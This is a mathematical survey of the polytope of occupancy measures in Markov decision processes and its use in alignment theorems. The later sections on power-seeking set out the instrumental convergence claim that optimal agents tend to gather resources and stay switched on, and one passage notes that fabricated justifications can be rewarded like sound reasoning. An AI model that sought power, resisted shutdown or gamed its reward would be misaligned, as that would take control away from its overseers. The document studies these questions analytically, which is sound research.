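# The polytope geometry of Markov decision processes and the alignment theorems that use it

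## Markov decision processes and the polytope of occupancy measures

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of sequential choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Richard Bellman introduced it in 1957, and it now underlies most of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. When there are finitely many states and actions, the long-run behaviours open to an agent form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid that may have many dimensions, and the agent's expected reward is a linear function on that polytope.

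Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have proved several theorems in this setting. They concern power-seeking, inferring a reward function from behaviour, the failure of rewards that only approximate the real goal, and whether an optimal agent ever needs to act at random. How much these theorems depend on the shape of the polytope is disputed, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing how the polytope arises.

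### The model

A finite MDP has a set $\mathcal{S}$ of states and a set $\mathcal{A}$ of actions. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The initial distribution $\mu$ gives the probability of starting in each state. The reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to each state-action pair, and the discount rate $\gamma \in [0, 1)$ sets how quickly rewards lose weight with delay.

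A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action $a$ in each state $s$. This notation assumes that the policy is memoryless, meaning that it uses only the current state. A policy is deterministic if it always picks the same action in a given state. Running a policy produces a random sequence of states and actions $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots$, and the return of that sequence is the discounted sum of its rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$. The expected return is denoted $J(\pi)$, and an optimal policy maximizes it.

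Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) work mostly with an MDP without a reward function in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, because the true reward is unknown in their problem. Separating out the reward is useful more generally because the polytope depends on the states, actions, transitions, starting distribution and discount rate, but not on the reward.

The smallest interesting example has two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, "stay" and "switch". Staying always keeps the agent in its current state, and switching always moves it to the other. The agent starts in state 1 and the discount rate is 1/2. There are four deterministic policies, since the agent can stay or switch in each state. A general memoryless policy is given by the probability $p$ of switching in state 1 and the probability $q$ of switching in state 2.

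### Occupancy measures

Expected return is generally not a linear function of the policy. In the two-state example, if every step in state 2 gives a reward of 1 and every step in state 1 gives 0, the expected return is $2p/(1+p+q)$, which is not linear in $p$. The formulas get more complicated with more states, although *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) shows that they are always ratios of polynomials in the policy's probabilities. A change of variables makes the expected return linear.

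The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends on each state-action pair:

$$\eta^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).$$

The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ sum to one, so the shares do too. With a discount rate of 1/2 the weights are 1/2 for the first step, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third and so on. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, describe the occupancy measure as what remains after averaging out time with a geometric distribution, which suggests a concrete picture. Toss a coin after every step and halt the process the first time it lands heads. Then $\eta(s,a)$ is the probability that the last thing the agent did was take action $a$ in state $s$. (For other discount rates, use a coin that lands heads with probability $1-\gamma$.)

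Papers differ on whether to include the factor $1-\gamma$ in the definition of the occupancy measure. Milosevic and Scherf and Müller and Montúfar include it. Karwowski and colleagues leave it out, so the entries of their occupancy measures sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$. This choice rescales the polytope without changing its shape.

Return becomes simple in these coordinates. Each visit to a pair $(s,a)$ at time $t$ contributes $\gamma^t R(s,a)$ to the return, and the occupancy measure has already added up the discounted chances of all such visits. Hence

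$$(1-\gamma)\,J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,\eta^{\pi}(s,a) = \langle R, \eta^{\pi} \rangle .$$

The right-hand side is an inner product, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists of numbers. The factor $1-\gamma$ is positive and the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. In the two-state example with rewards for state 2, the ratio above is 2 times the sum of two coordinates, the shares of time on "2 stay" and "2 switch".

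### The flow equations and the linear programme

Not every list of shares that sums to one is the occupancy measure of some policy. An agent that starts in state 1 cannot spend all its time in state 2, for instance. The restriction comes from following probability through the process. Halting at the first step in state $s$ has probability $(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$. At any later step, the agent can only be in $s$ because it was in some state $s'$ one step earlier, took some action $a'$, and the transition led to $s$; the extra step costs one factor of $\gamma$. Adding these up over all times gives one equation for each state:

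$$\sum_{a} \eta(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,\eta(s',a').$$

These are the flow equations. The left side is the share of time in $s$, and the right side accounts for where that share comes from. Summing them over all states forces the total to be one, so that condition need not be added by hand. Write $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4$ for the shares of "1 stay", "1 switch", "2 stay" and "2 switch". In the two-state example the equations are

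$$x_1 + x_2 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(x_1 + x_4), \qquad x_3 + x_4 = \tfrac12(x_2 + x_3).$$

Every occupancy measure satisfies the flow equations and has no negative entries. Conversely, every non-negative solution of the flow equations is an occupancy measure, as shown below. Finding an optimal policy therefore amounts to maximising $\langle R, \eta\rangle$ over all non-negative $\eta$ that satisfy the flow equations. This is a linear programme, because the objective and the constraints are linear. Müller and Montúfar trace this formulation to papers by Manne and De Ghellinck in 1960 and d'Epenoux in 1963.

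The reformulation saves a great deal of work. With 20 states and 3 actions, there are $3^{20}$ deterministic policies, about 3.5 billion, but the linear programme has only 60 unknowns and 20 equations, and standard solvers can solve it immediately. The reformulation also implies that some optimal policy is always deterministic, which the next section discusses.

### From occupancy back to policy

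A solution of the linear programme is a list of shares, and an agent needs a policy. The way back is to ask, of the time spent in each state, what fraction went to each action:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\eta(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \eta(s,a')} .$$

The formula breaks down where the denominator is zero, which happens exactly when the agent never visits $s$. There the policy may do anything. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, prove that this freedom is the only one: a memoryless policy produces $\eta$ if and only if it agrees with the formula at every visited state. (Karwowski and colleagues print the formula with an extra factor of $1-\gamma$ in front, which must be a slip, since the ratios already sum to one.)

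We still need to show that the recovered policy $\pi$ has the occupancy measure it came from. Let $\eta$ be any non-negative solution of the flow equations, and let $m(s)$ be its total share for state $s$. Substituting $m(s')\pi(a' \mid s')$ for each $\eta(s',a')$ on the right-hand side gives a system of linear equations in $m$ alone, one for each state. This system has exactly one solution because $\gamma$ is below 1. The state shares of $\pi$ also solve it, by the derivation in the last section, so they equal $m$, and $\eta$ is the occupancy measure of $\pi$. This proves the converse, so the occupancy measures are exactly the non-negative solutions of the flow equations.

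### Memory adds nothing to the set

So far the policies have been memoryless. An agent could also base its actions on its whole history, but this would not let it reach any new occupancy measures. The derivation of the flow equations used only the fact that transitions depend on the current state and action, with no assumption about how the agent chose the action. The occupancy measure of a history-dependent policy therefore satisfies the same equations, and the formula of the last section turns that measure into a memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure.

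In the two-state example, consider an agent that tosses a fair coin at the start. On heads it stays in state 1 forever, and on tails it switches immediately and stays in state 2. The agent needs memory because it tosses the coin only on its first step in state 1. The "heads" behaviour has shares $(1,0,0,0)$ and the "tails" behaviour has shares $(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$, so the agent has their average, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac14,\tfrac14,0)$. State 1 has a total share of 3/4, and switching accounts for a third of that. A memoryless agent that switches out of state 1 with probability 1/3 at every step, and stays in state 2 once there, has the same shares.

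The two agents still produce different distributions over histories. The coin-tosser stays in state 1 forever with probability one half, while the memoryless agent eventually leaves with probability one. Occupancy measures average over such differences, which doesn't matter if the reward depends only on the current state and action, but can matter if it depends on the whole history.

*Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) gives a general proof of the equivalence. The result for finite and countable processes is much older. Laroche and Tachet Des Combes (2023) note in *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs* that textbooks have reported it for decades, and they extend it to continuous states and actions, where the proof raises technical difficulties.

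### Why the set is a polytope, and how large it is

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The set of occupancy measures is convex because the coin-tossing agent can reach every point on the line between two policies' occupancy measures by varying the bias of the coin it tosses at the start to choose between them. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities can give a different point. An agent that switches out of state 1 with probability 1/2 at each step, halfway between "never" and "always", has shares $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13,0)$, which is two thirds of the way along the line towards "always" rather than at the midpoint.

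A bounded set defined by finitely many linear equations and inequalities is a convex polytope. It has finitely many corners and is their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages. Here the corners are the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies. Müller and Montúfar credit this result to Derman's 1970 book, and Karwowski and colleagues give a constructive proof.

An occupancy measure $\eta$ whose policy randomises can be split into occupancy measures of deterministic policies by repeated subtraction. We first choose a deterministic policy that, in every state $\eta$ visits, takes an action with positive weight under $\eta$. If $x$ is the occupancy measure of that policy, we subtract from $\eta$ the largest multiple of $x$ that leaves no entry negative, which reduces at least one positive entry to zero. We then rescale the remainder to sum to one. The result still satisfies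 the flow equations because $\eta$ and $x$ both do, so it is an occupancy measure, and its policy randomises less than that of $\eta$. We repeat these steps until only a deterministic policy remains.

In the two-state example, the policy that picks "stay" or "switch" with equal probability everywhere has shares of time $(\tfrac38,\tfrac38,\tfrac18,\tfrac18)$. The deterministic policy that always switches has shares $(0,\tfrac23,0,\tfrac13)$. We can subtract at most 3/8 of these, which uses up all of "2 switch". The remainder, rescaled to sum to 1, is $(\tfrac35,\tfrac15,\tfrac15,0)$. Subtracting 2/5 of a second deterministic policy's shares, $(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$, leaves a multiple of a third's, $(1,0,0,0)$. The random policy therefore has the same shares of time as choosing one of these three deterministic policies at the start, with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, and following it throughout.

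The polytope has dimension at most $|\mathcal{S}|(|\mathcal{A}|-1)$. It lies in a space with one coordinate for each state-action pair, $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$ in all, and each of the $|\mathcal{S}|$ flow equations removes one dimension. The equations are independent because keeping a single action for each state reduces them to a square system with a unique solution, which could not happen if one equation followed from the others. A policy also has $|\mathcal{S}|(|\mathcal{A}|-1)$ free parameters, since the action probabilities in each state must sum to one. The polytope loses the dimensions for any state that no policy can reach, because that state's coordinates are all zero.

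### The triangle

The polytope of the two-state example is two-dimensional because its four coordinates satisfy two equations. Its corners come from the four deterministic policies. Each corner's coordinates are the shares in the order (1 stay, 1 switch, 2 stay, 2 switch).

| In state 1 | In state 2 | What happens | Occupancy measure | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | stay | remains in 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | A |
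| stay | switch | remains in 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | A |
| switch | stay | moves to 2 and remains there | (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0) | B |
| switch | switch | alternates between 1 and 2 | (0, 2/3, 0, 1/3) | C |

The entries for C come from a geometric series. The alternating agent is in state 1 at times 0, 2, 4 and so on, with total weight $\tfrac12(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \cdots) = \tfrac23$, and in state 2 at the other times, with the remaining weight $\tfrac13$.

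The four policies give only three corners, so the polytope is a triangle. The first two rows coincide because an agent that stays in state 1 never reaches state 2, and its choice of action there has no effect. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) likewise notes that, in processes with a fixed last step, deterministic policies that differ only at unreachable states have identical frequency vectors.

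The collapse depends on where the agent starts. Müller and Montúfar prove that if every policy visits every state with positive probability, the polytope has the same arrangement of corners, edges and higher-dimensional faces as the set of policies. In the two-state example, the set of policies is a square, with $p$ along one side and $q$ along the other. When the agent always starts in state 1, one side of the square collapses to corner A, and the polytope is a triangle. If the agent instead starts in state 2 with probability 1/10, corner A splits in two and the polytope becomes a quadrilateral. The two new corners are (0.9, 0, 0.1, 0), for the agent that always stays, and (0.95, 0, 0, 0.05), for the agent that stays in state 1 but switches out of state 2.

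### Vertices, faces and normal cones

A vertex is a corner of the polytope. A face is the set of points at which some linear function is largest. The triangle has seven faces: the three vertices, the three edges and the whole triangle, which is the face given by a constant function. Since expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, a face is the set of all optimal occupancy measures for some reward function. On the edge BC the agent always switches in state 1, on AB it never switches in state 2, and on AC it never stays in state 2.

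Let the reward function be $R = (r_1, r_2, r_3, r_4)$, in the same order as the shares. Its value at the three vertices is

$$\langle R, A\rangle = r_1, \qquad \langle R, B\rangle = \frac{r_2 + r_3}{2}, \qquad \langle R, C\rangle = \frac{2r_2 + r_4}{3}.$$

The best vertex is the one with the largest value. If every action in state 2 has reward 1 and all others have reward 0, the values are 0, 1/2 and 1/3, and the best behaviour is to go to state 2 and stay there. If only switching states has reward 1, the values are 0, 1/2 and 1, and alternating is best. If every action has reward 1 except staying in state 1, B and C tie at 1, and the whole edge between them is optimal. The agent must leave state 1 whenever it is there, but its choice in state 2 doesn't matter.

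The normal cone of a vertex is the set of reward functions for which that vertex is optimal. For A it consists of the reward functions with $2r_1 \geq r_2 + r_3$ and $3r_1 \geq 2r_2 + r_4$. It is a cone because multiplying a reward function by a positive number does not change which vertices are optimal. The three cones fill the space of reward functions and overlap only along their boundaries, where two or more vertices are optimal. The normal fan is the collection of all these cones, including the smaller ones that belong to edges and other faces. In these terms, theorems about power-seeking compare the cones of different kinds of behaviour.

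The cones show why the size of a change in reward is a poor guide to its effect. Take $R = (r_1, 0, 1, 0)$, for which the values at A, B and C are $r_1$, 1/2 and 0. As $r_1$ rises from minus one thousand to 0.49, B remains optimal, so the agent's behaviour need not change. Between 0.49 and 0.51 the reward function crosses from one cone into the next, and the best policy changes from leaving state 1 immediately to never leaving it. *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (Hidajat, 2026) builds a theory of changing environments on this contrast, with a fixed number of steps and with losses to minimise instead of rewards to maximise. An agent that keeps to the previously optimal face incurs no extra loss while the losses move within one cone, however far they move, but may incur a large one when they cross into another. Wu and colleagues find the same discontinuity in a problem where one party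 adjusts another's rewards to steer it. A small error about those rewards can leave the first party much worse off, because the second party's best response does not vary continuously.

The occupancy polytope is easily confused with the set of value functions. A value function gives a policy's expected return from each starting state under one fixed reward function. *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (Dadashi, Ali Taïga and colleagues, 2019) shows that the set of value functions is a finite union of convex polytopes, which need not be convex and may intersect itself.

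There are three competing views of what the polytope's geometry contributes to the alignment theorems. The first is that the geometry explains the results. Karwowski and colleagues, for example, explain the failure of imperfect rewards by the way an optimiser's path turns when it hits the polytope's boundary. The second is that symmetry explains the results, because permuting which outcomes carry which rewards turns one reward function into many others, and that convexity is unnecessary. The third is that the theorems, even if correct and well explained, may have little bearing on real agents, which are seldom optimal and rarely face a small MDP whose state they can see.

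## Why some optimal policy is always deterministic

Every finite MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, whatever its reward function, so an agent that can see the state never needs to act at random. Only one of the two standard proofs uses the polytope, which makes the theorem a good first test of how much the geometry explains.

### The proof from the polytope

Let $\eta$ be the occupancy measure of any policy, including one that randomises or uses its history. It is a weighted average of the occupancy measures $\eta_i$ of deterministic policies, with weights $w_i$ that sum to one. Reward is linear in the occupancy measure, so

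$$\langle R, \eta \rangle = \sum_i w_i \langle R, \eta_i \rangle .$$

An average cannot exceed the largest number being averaged, so some deterministic policy does at least as well as $\eta$. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so one of them is best, and no policy of any kind beats it. The same argument shows that a linear function on any polytope reaches its maximum at a vertex.

### The proof from dynamic programming

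The other proof works with action values. Let $Q^*$ be the solution of the Bellman optimality equation,

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a'),$$

and let $V^*(s)$ be the largest of the values $Q^*(s,a)$ in state $s$. The equation has exactly one solution. Its right-hand side turns any list of action values into a new list, and it shrinks the largest difference between two lists by a factor of at least $\gamma$, so repeating the step leads every list to the same limit.

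Define the gap of an action as $g(s,a) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$, which is never negative. For any policy $\pi$ and any starting state $s_0$,

$$V^*(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t g(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $V^\pi(s_0)$ is the policy's expected return from $s_0$. To see why, note that the gap at time $t$ is $V^*(s_t)$ minus the immediate reward and minus $\gamma$ times the expected value of $V^*(s_{t+1})$. In the discounted sum every $V^*$ term after the first cancels, which leaves $V^*(s_0)$ minus the return. No policy can therefore earn more than $V^*$, and a policy earns exactly that if it always picks an action with zero gap. Such a policy is called greedy, and picking one zero-gap action per state makes it deterministic.

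In the two-state example with a reward of 1 for every action in state 2, the optimal values are $V^*(1) = 1$ and $V^*(2) = 2$. Staying in state 1 and switching out of state 2 each have a gap of 1/2, and the other two actions have no gap. The greedy policy, which corresponds to vertex B, moves to state 2 and stays there. The alternating agent at vertex C incurs the gap of 1/2 at times 1, 3, 5 and so on, for a total discounted loss of 1/3.

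### How the proofs compare

The dynamic-programming proof gives a stronger result, because it produces a single greedy policy that is optimal from every starting state, while the polytope depends on the starting distribution. Suppose that only staying in state 1 earns a reward and that the agent starts there. The best vertex is A, and the linear programme does not determine the action in state 2, because the agent never gets there. "Stay everywhere" is therefore optimal for this start, although it would earn nothing if the agent started in state 2. The greedy policy switches from state 2 to state 1, where it can earn the reward.

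The theorem therefore depends less on the geometry than the first proof suggests. Lecture notes such as *MDP Basics* call it part of the fundamental theorem of MDPs and derive it from value functions. But the polytope proof needs only linearity and a description of the corners, and both can still hold when the conditions for greedy choice fail. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2024) extends part of this proof to very general state and action spaces without discounting. Some policies in that setting have infinite occupancy measures, but every finite extreme point still comes from a deterministic policy.

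### Which sets of policies can be optimal

A reward function may have many optimal policies, but not every set of policies can be the optimal set. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) characterises the sets that can. If each state has a non-empty set of allowed actions, then the policies that use only allowed actions, in any mixture, are the optimal set of the reward function that gives 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others. Conversely, every reward function's optimal set has this form, where the allowed actions are those with zero gap.

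This is a statement about faces. Averaging the gap formula over starting states gives

$$(1-\gamma)\,\big(J^* - J(\pi)\big) = \langle g, \eta^\pi \rangle,$$

where $J^*$ is the best possible return. A policy is optimal exactly when its occupancy measure is zero on every pair with a positive gap. The only inequalities that define the polytope are $\eta(s,a) \geq 0$, so every face comes from setting some coordinates to zero. In a state that the agent visits, a zero coordinate means that it never takes that action there. To pick a face is to pick the allowed actions.

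As stated, the characterisation holds only if every policy visits every state, or if "optimal" means optimal from every starting state. It fails for the triangle with $R = (\tfrac12, 0, 1, 0)$, where vertices A and B tie at 1/2 and C scores 0. "Stay, switch" is optimal because it never leaves state 1, and "switch, stay" is also optimal. But "switch, switch", which combines an action from each, gives C. If the agent sometimes starts in state 2, the polytope is a quadrilateral with nine faces, one for each way to choose a non-empty set of allowed actions in each state (three choices per state).

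A reward function can therefore make a random policy optimal, but not uniquely optimal. Skalse and Abate give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. A reward function also cannot express the task "always go in the same direction", because if always going left and always going right are both optimal, so is any mixture of the two. Randomness can become necessary when a memoryless agent cannot see the full state, when the objective is not linear in the occupancy measure, or when training penalises distance from a reference policy.

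### A finite list and sudden jumps

Because of this theorem, alignment arguments about what an optimal agent would do under an unknown reward function need to compare only deterministic policies, which form a finite but possibly very long list. Ties have zero volume in the space of reward functions, so a reward function drawn at random from a smooth distribution has a single optimal vertex with probability one. Dynamic programming is enough to obtain the list, but the polytope also shows which reward functions make each policy optimal and which policies are neighbours.

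A finite list also means that optimal behaviour cannot always change gradually as the rewards change. Xu (2025) shows in *The Policy Cliff* that if no reward changes by more than $\varepsilon$, no optimal action value changes by more than $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, but the optimal policy can still change abruptly. Where two actions tie for optimal, Xu raises the value of one by $\varepsilon$ and uses the Bellman equation to find a reward function that produces the new values. This reward function differs from the original by at most $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$, yet it makes the favoured action the only optimal one in that state. A policy that chooses evenly among tied actions changes abruptly too, because it must switch to choosing only the favoured action to remain optimal.

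Xu uses this to explain failures of language models. If the reward checks only the final answer, sound reasoning and a fabricated justification can earn the same reward, and a slight bonus or penalty can then determine which one is optimal. The proof assumes that the policy is exactly optimal, which is a strong assumption about trained models. Xu also shows that adding a bonus for randomness makes the policy change continuously with the reward.

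The earlier jump from B to A, where $R = (r_1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $r_1$ rises from 0.49 to 0.51, shows the same contrast. The best value of $\langle R, \eta\rangle$ rises only from 0.50 to 0.51, while the share of time in state 2 drops from 1/2 to zero. An agent that kept its old behaviour would lose only 0.01 as measured by $R$. But if the designers wanted the agent to spend time in state 2, and $R$ captured that only roughly, the jump eliminates all the time they wanted it to spend there.

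### The normal fan

The normal fan shows where all the jumps are. Reward functions in the two-state example have four coordinates, but only two numbers affect the choice of vertex:

$$b = \langle R,B\rangle - \langle R,A\rangle, \qquad c = \langle R,C\rangle - \langle R,A\rangle .$$

Plot $b$ horizontally and $c$ vertically. A is optimal in the quadrant where both are negative, B where $b$ is positive and larger than $c$, and C where $c$ is positive and larger than $b$. Three half-lines from the origin separate these regions. A and B tie on the one pointing down, A and C on the one pointing left, and B and C on the diagonal pointing up and to the right. At the origin all three tie. The fan thus has seven pieces, one for each face of the triangle, and larger faces have smaller cones: a vertex gets a whole region, an edge gets a half-line and the triangle itself gets a point. (In the full four-dimensional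 space each piece has two more dimensions, along which every policy's return changes equally.)

Hidajat defines the price of a reward function crossing one of these half-lines as the least an agent can lose under the new rewards if it stays on the previously optimal face. If an agent always stays on the previously optimal face, its total loss from the second round on is exactly the sum of these minimum losses, plus whatever it loses by choosing a poor point within a face.

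The fan is usually far too large to list, but without listing it we can still compute the smallest loss from keeping an old optimal policy after the rewards change. Hidajat shows that this loss is the smallest expected sum of gaps, under the new rewards, over the policies that were optimal before. The dynamic-programming proof uses the same formula, here with a fixed number of steps $H$. In a layered process where the old policy loses a fixed amount at every step from $h$ onward, the total loss is $H-h+1$ times that amount, so it is larger the earlier the policy goes wrong.

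A reward function far from the walls of its cone leaves room for error in estimating returns. Hidajat calls the smallest gap between the optimal return and the return of any vertex off the optimal face the margin. If the estimate of every policy's return is off by less than half the margin, the deterministic policy with the highest estimate is optimal. For $R = (0,0,1,0)$, the triangle's vertices have returns 0, 1/2 and 0, so the margin is 1/2 and errors below 1/4 cannot make a suboptimal vertex look best.

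### Constraints create corners that need randomisation

Even when the agent observes the full state, adding a constraint can make every optimal policy stochastic. In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises one reward while keeping the expected total of some other quantity, such as risk or energy use, within a limit. This constraint is linear in the occupancy measure, so the problem is still a linear programme. But the constraint cuts off part of the polytope, which can create new corners that correspond to stochastic policies.

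Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for staying in state 2 and nothing otherwise, but state 2 is hazardous, so the agent may spend at most a quarter of its discounted time there. This limit removes B and C and leaves a smaller triangle.

| Corner | Occupancy measure | Policy | Value of $\langle R,\eta\rangle$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0, 0) | always stay in 1 | 0 |
| D | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0) | leave 1 with probability 1/3 at each step, then stay in 2 | 1/4 |
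| E | (1/4, 1/2, 0, 1/4) | leave 1 with probability 2/3 at each step, always return from 2 | 0 |

The unique best point is D, where the agent must randomise in state 1. The only deterministic behaviour within the budget is A, which gives zero reward.

With $K$ constraints, some optimal policy uses at most $K$ more actions than a deterministic policy would, counted over all states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996) proves this even for countably many states. In the finite case, it follows from counting the positive entries at a corner of the cut polytope. The corner is fixed by the flow equations of the visited states and at most $K$ constraints, and it has at most one positive entry per equation. Each visited state needs at least one positive entry, so at most $K$ remain for additional actions. For example, D has three positive entries for two states.

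The agent can also choose a deterministic policy at random at the start and follow it from then on. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008), in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, show that a mixture of $K+1$ deterministic policies is enough, and that these can be ordered so that each differs from the next in only one state. Their method simplifies a formula for splitting a policy at a single state, from Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs. Here D is an even mixture of "stay, stay" and "switch, stay". An agent that mixes this way meets the budget only on average, because in half of its runs it goes straight to state 2 and spends twice the permitted share there.

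The main advantage of the dynamic-programming proof disappears under constraints, because the best policy can depend on the starting distribution. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example with a left and a right state where only the first step counts. Moving from left to right earns 1 under the main reward but −1 under a second reward, and the expected total of the second reward must not be negative. Starting on the right earns 1 under both. An agent that always starts on the left must stay there, while one that starts there three quarters of the time should stay with probability 2/3.

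Turning the constraint into a penalty and maximising a single reward does not solve the problem, as the post explains and the normal fan shows. In the hazardous-state example, subtract a penalty $\lambda$ for each step in state 2. A then scores 0 and B scores $(1-\lambda)/2$. The optimum is B, which breaks the budget, when $\lambda < 1$, and A, which earns nothing, when $\lambda > 1$. At $\lambda = 1$ the whole edge from A to B is optimal, including D, but the reward does not favour D over its neighbours. Skalse and Abate prove more broadly that no Markovian reward, meaning one that depends only on the current state, the action and possibly the next state, ranks all policies by "first meet the threshold, then maximise the second reward", unless the threshold is irrelevant or the two rewards already agree.

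Designers may want a deterministic policy because random decisions are hard to explain or reproduce, but requiring one also makes the problem computationally harder. The same post proves that deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard. The proof turns a map of $N$ places into an MDP that gives a reward of 1 each time the agent leaves home. A deterministic policy has a return of exactly $1/(1-\gamma^N)$ only if it returns home every $N$ steps, having visited every other place once, and finding such a tour is a classic hard problem. If the agent may randomise, the same question can be answered by linear programming.

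Randomisation can become unnecessary again in continuous state spaces. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2018) shows that deterministic optimal policies exist for a class of constrained problems in which each individual state always has probability zero. The agent can then use fine details of the state, instead of a coin flip, to choose between actions.

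## Power-seeking as a fact about the shape of the polytope

Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with very different goals would take many of the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on. Bostrom named this the instrumental convergence thesis. Critics replied that it projects human instincts onto machines. For an optimal agent in a finite MDP, the dispute becomes one about how much of the space of reward functions makes it optimal to keep options open, which is a question about normal cones. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved the first theorems on this question in its own vocabulary, most of which translates directly into geometry.

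### The case study

The running example has eight states. From the start, the agent can go to a terminal state T, which it can never leave, or enter the left or right hallway. The left hallway leads to two rooms, L1 and L2. The agent can stay in L1 indefinitely, but from L2 it must go straight back to L1. The right hallway leads to rooms R1 and R2, where the agent can stay in either room or move between them.

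Rewards in this setting depend only on the state. Turner and colleagues therefore describe a policy by its state visit distribution,

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}],$$

where $\mathbf{e}_{s}$ is the list with a 1 for state $s$ and 0 for every other state, and the agent starts in $s$. This is the occupancy measure with the actions in each state added together and without the factor $1-\gamma$. Adding up the actions projects the occupancy polytope onto a space with one coordinate per state, and the projection can flatten it.

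The two rooms on the right are the two-state example of the earlier sections. In state coordinates, with a discount rate of 1/2, its vertices become A = (1, 0), B = (1/2, 1/2) and C = (2/3, 1/3). C lies on the line between A and B, so the triangle collapses to a segment. Alternating between the rooms is never the only optimal policy, because settling in the better room does at least as well.

Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution non-dominated if, for some reward function and some discount rate, it is strictly better than every other. Wu and colleagues define a vertex in the same way, as the only maximiser of some linear function. The non-dominated distributions are therefore the vertices of the projected polytope. The discount rate does not affect which policies produce them, because whenever we change it, we can adjust the rewards so that every state keeps its optimal value. The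 same actions then lead to the most valuable next states, so the same policies remain optimal.

### POWER as average height

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their measure, POWER, averages the best attainable value over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

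Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent cannot control. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. One action seeks more POWER than another if the expected POWER of the state it leads to is at least as high. If an agent can move to any of $n$ states and stay there, and the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, its POWER is the expected maximum of $n$ draws, $n/(n+1)$.

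For a fixed reward function, the best attainable value is the maximum of a linear function over the polytope, which is the polytope's height in the direction of that reward function. POWER is the average of this height over reward directions, after removing the first step and rescaling the shares to sum to one.

Uniform rewards make the link to size exact. Replacing every reward $r$ by $1-r$ leaves the distribution unchanged but turns the worst policy into the best one. The average best value is therefore one minus the average worst value, which gives

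$$\mathrm{POWER} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[\text{best value} - \text{worst value}].$$

The difference between the best and worst values is the width of the polytope in the direction of the reward function. POWER therefore equals 1/2 plus half the average width.

| Current state | Possible shares of future time | Average width | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | a single point | 0 | 1/2 |
| L1 | a segment from "always L1" to "alternate, starting with L2" | $\frac{1}{3(1+\gamma)}$ | $\frac{2/3+\gamma/2}{1+\gamma}$ |
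| R1 | a segment from "always R1" to "always R2" | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Two independent uniform rewards differ by 1/3 on average, which gives the entry for R1. The segment for L1 is shorter by a factor of $1+\gamma$ because an agent that prefers L2 can be in L2 only every other step. The POWER of L1 falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as the discount rate rises from 0 to 1, and is about 0.61 at a discount rate of 1/2.

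If one state's polytope contains another's, the first polytope is at least as high in every direction, so the first state has at least as much POWER for every distribution of rewards. The polytopes of L1 and R1 involve different rooms and neither contains the other, so their ranking depends on the distribution. If only L1 ever carries a reward, L1 has more POWER than R1, and if only T does, T has the most. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a way to compare states without choosing a distribution.

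### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

The solution is to compare each reward function with its rearrangements. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all versions produced by permuting which states receive which rewards. With eight states and eight different rewards, the orbit has 40,320 members. A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, whose members come from applying each permutation to every reward function in the distribution.

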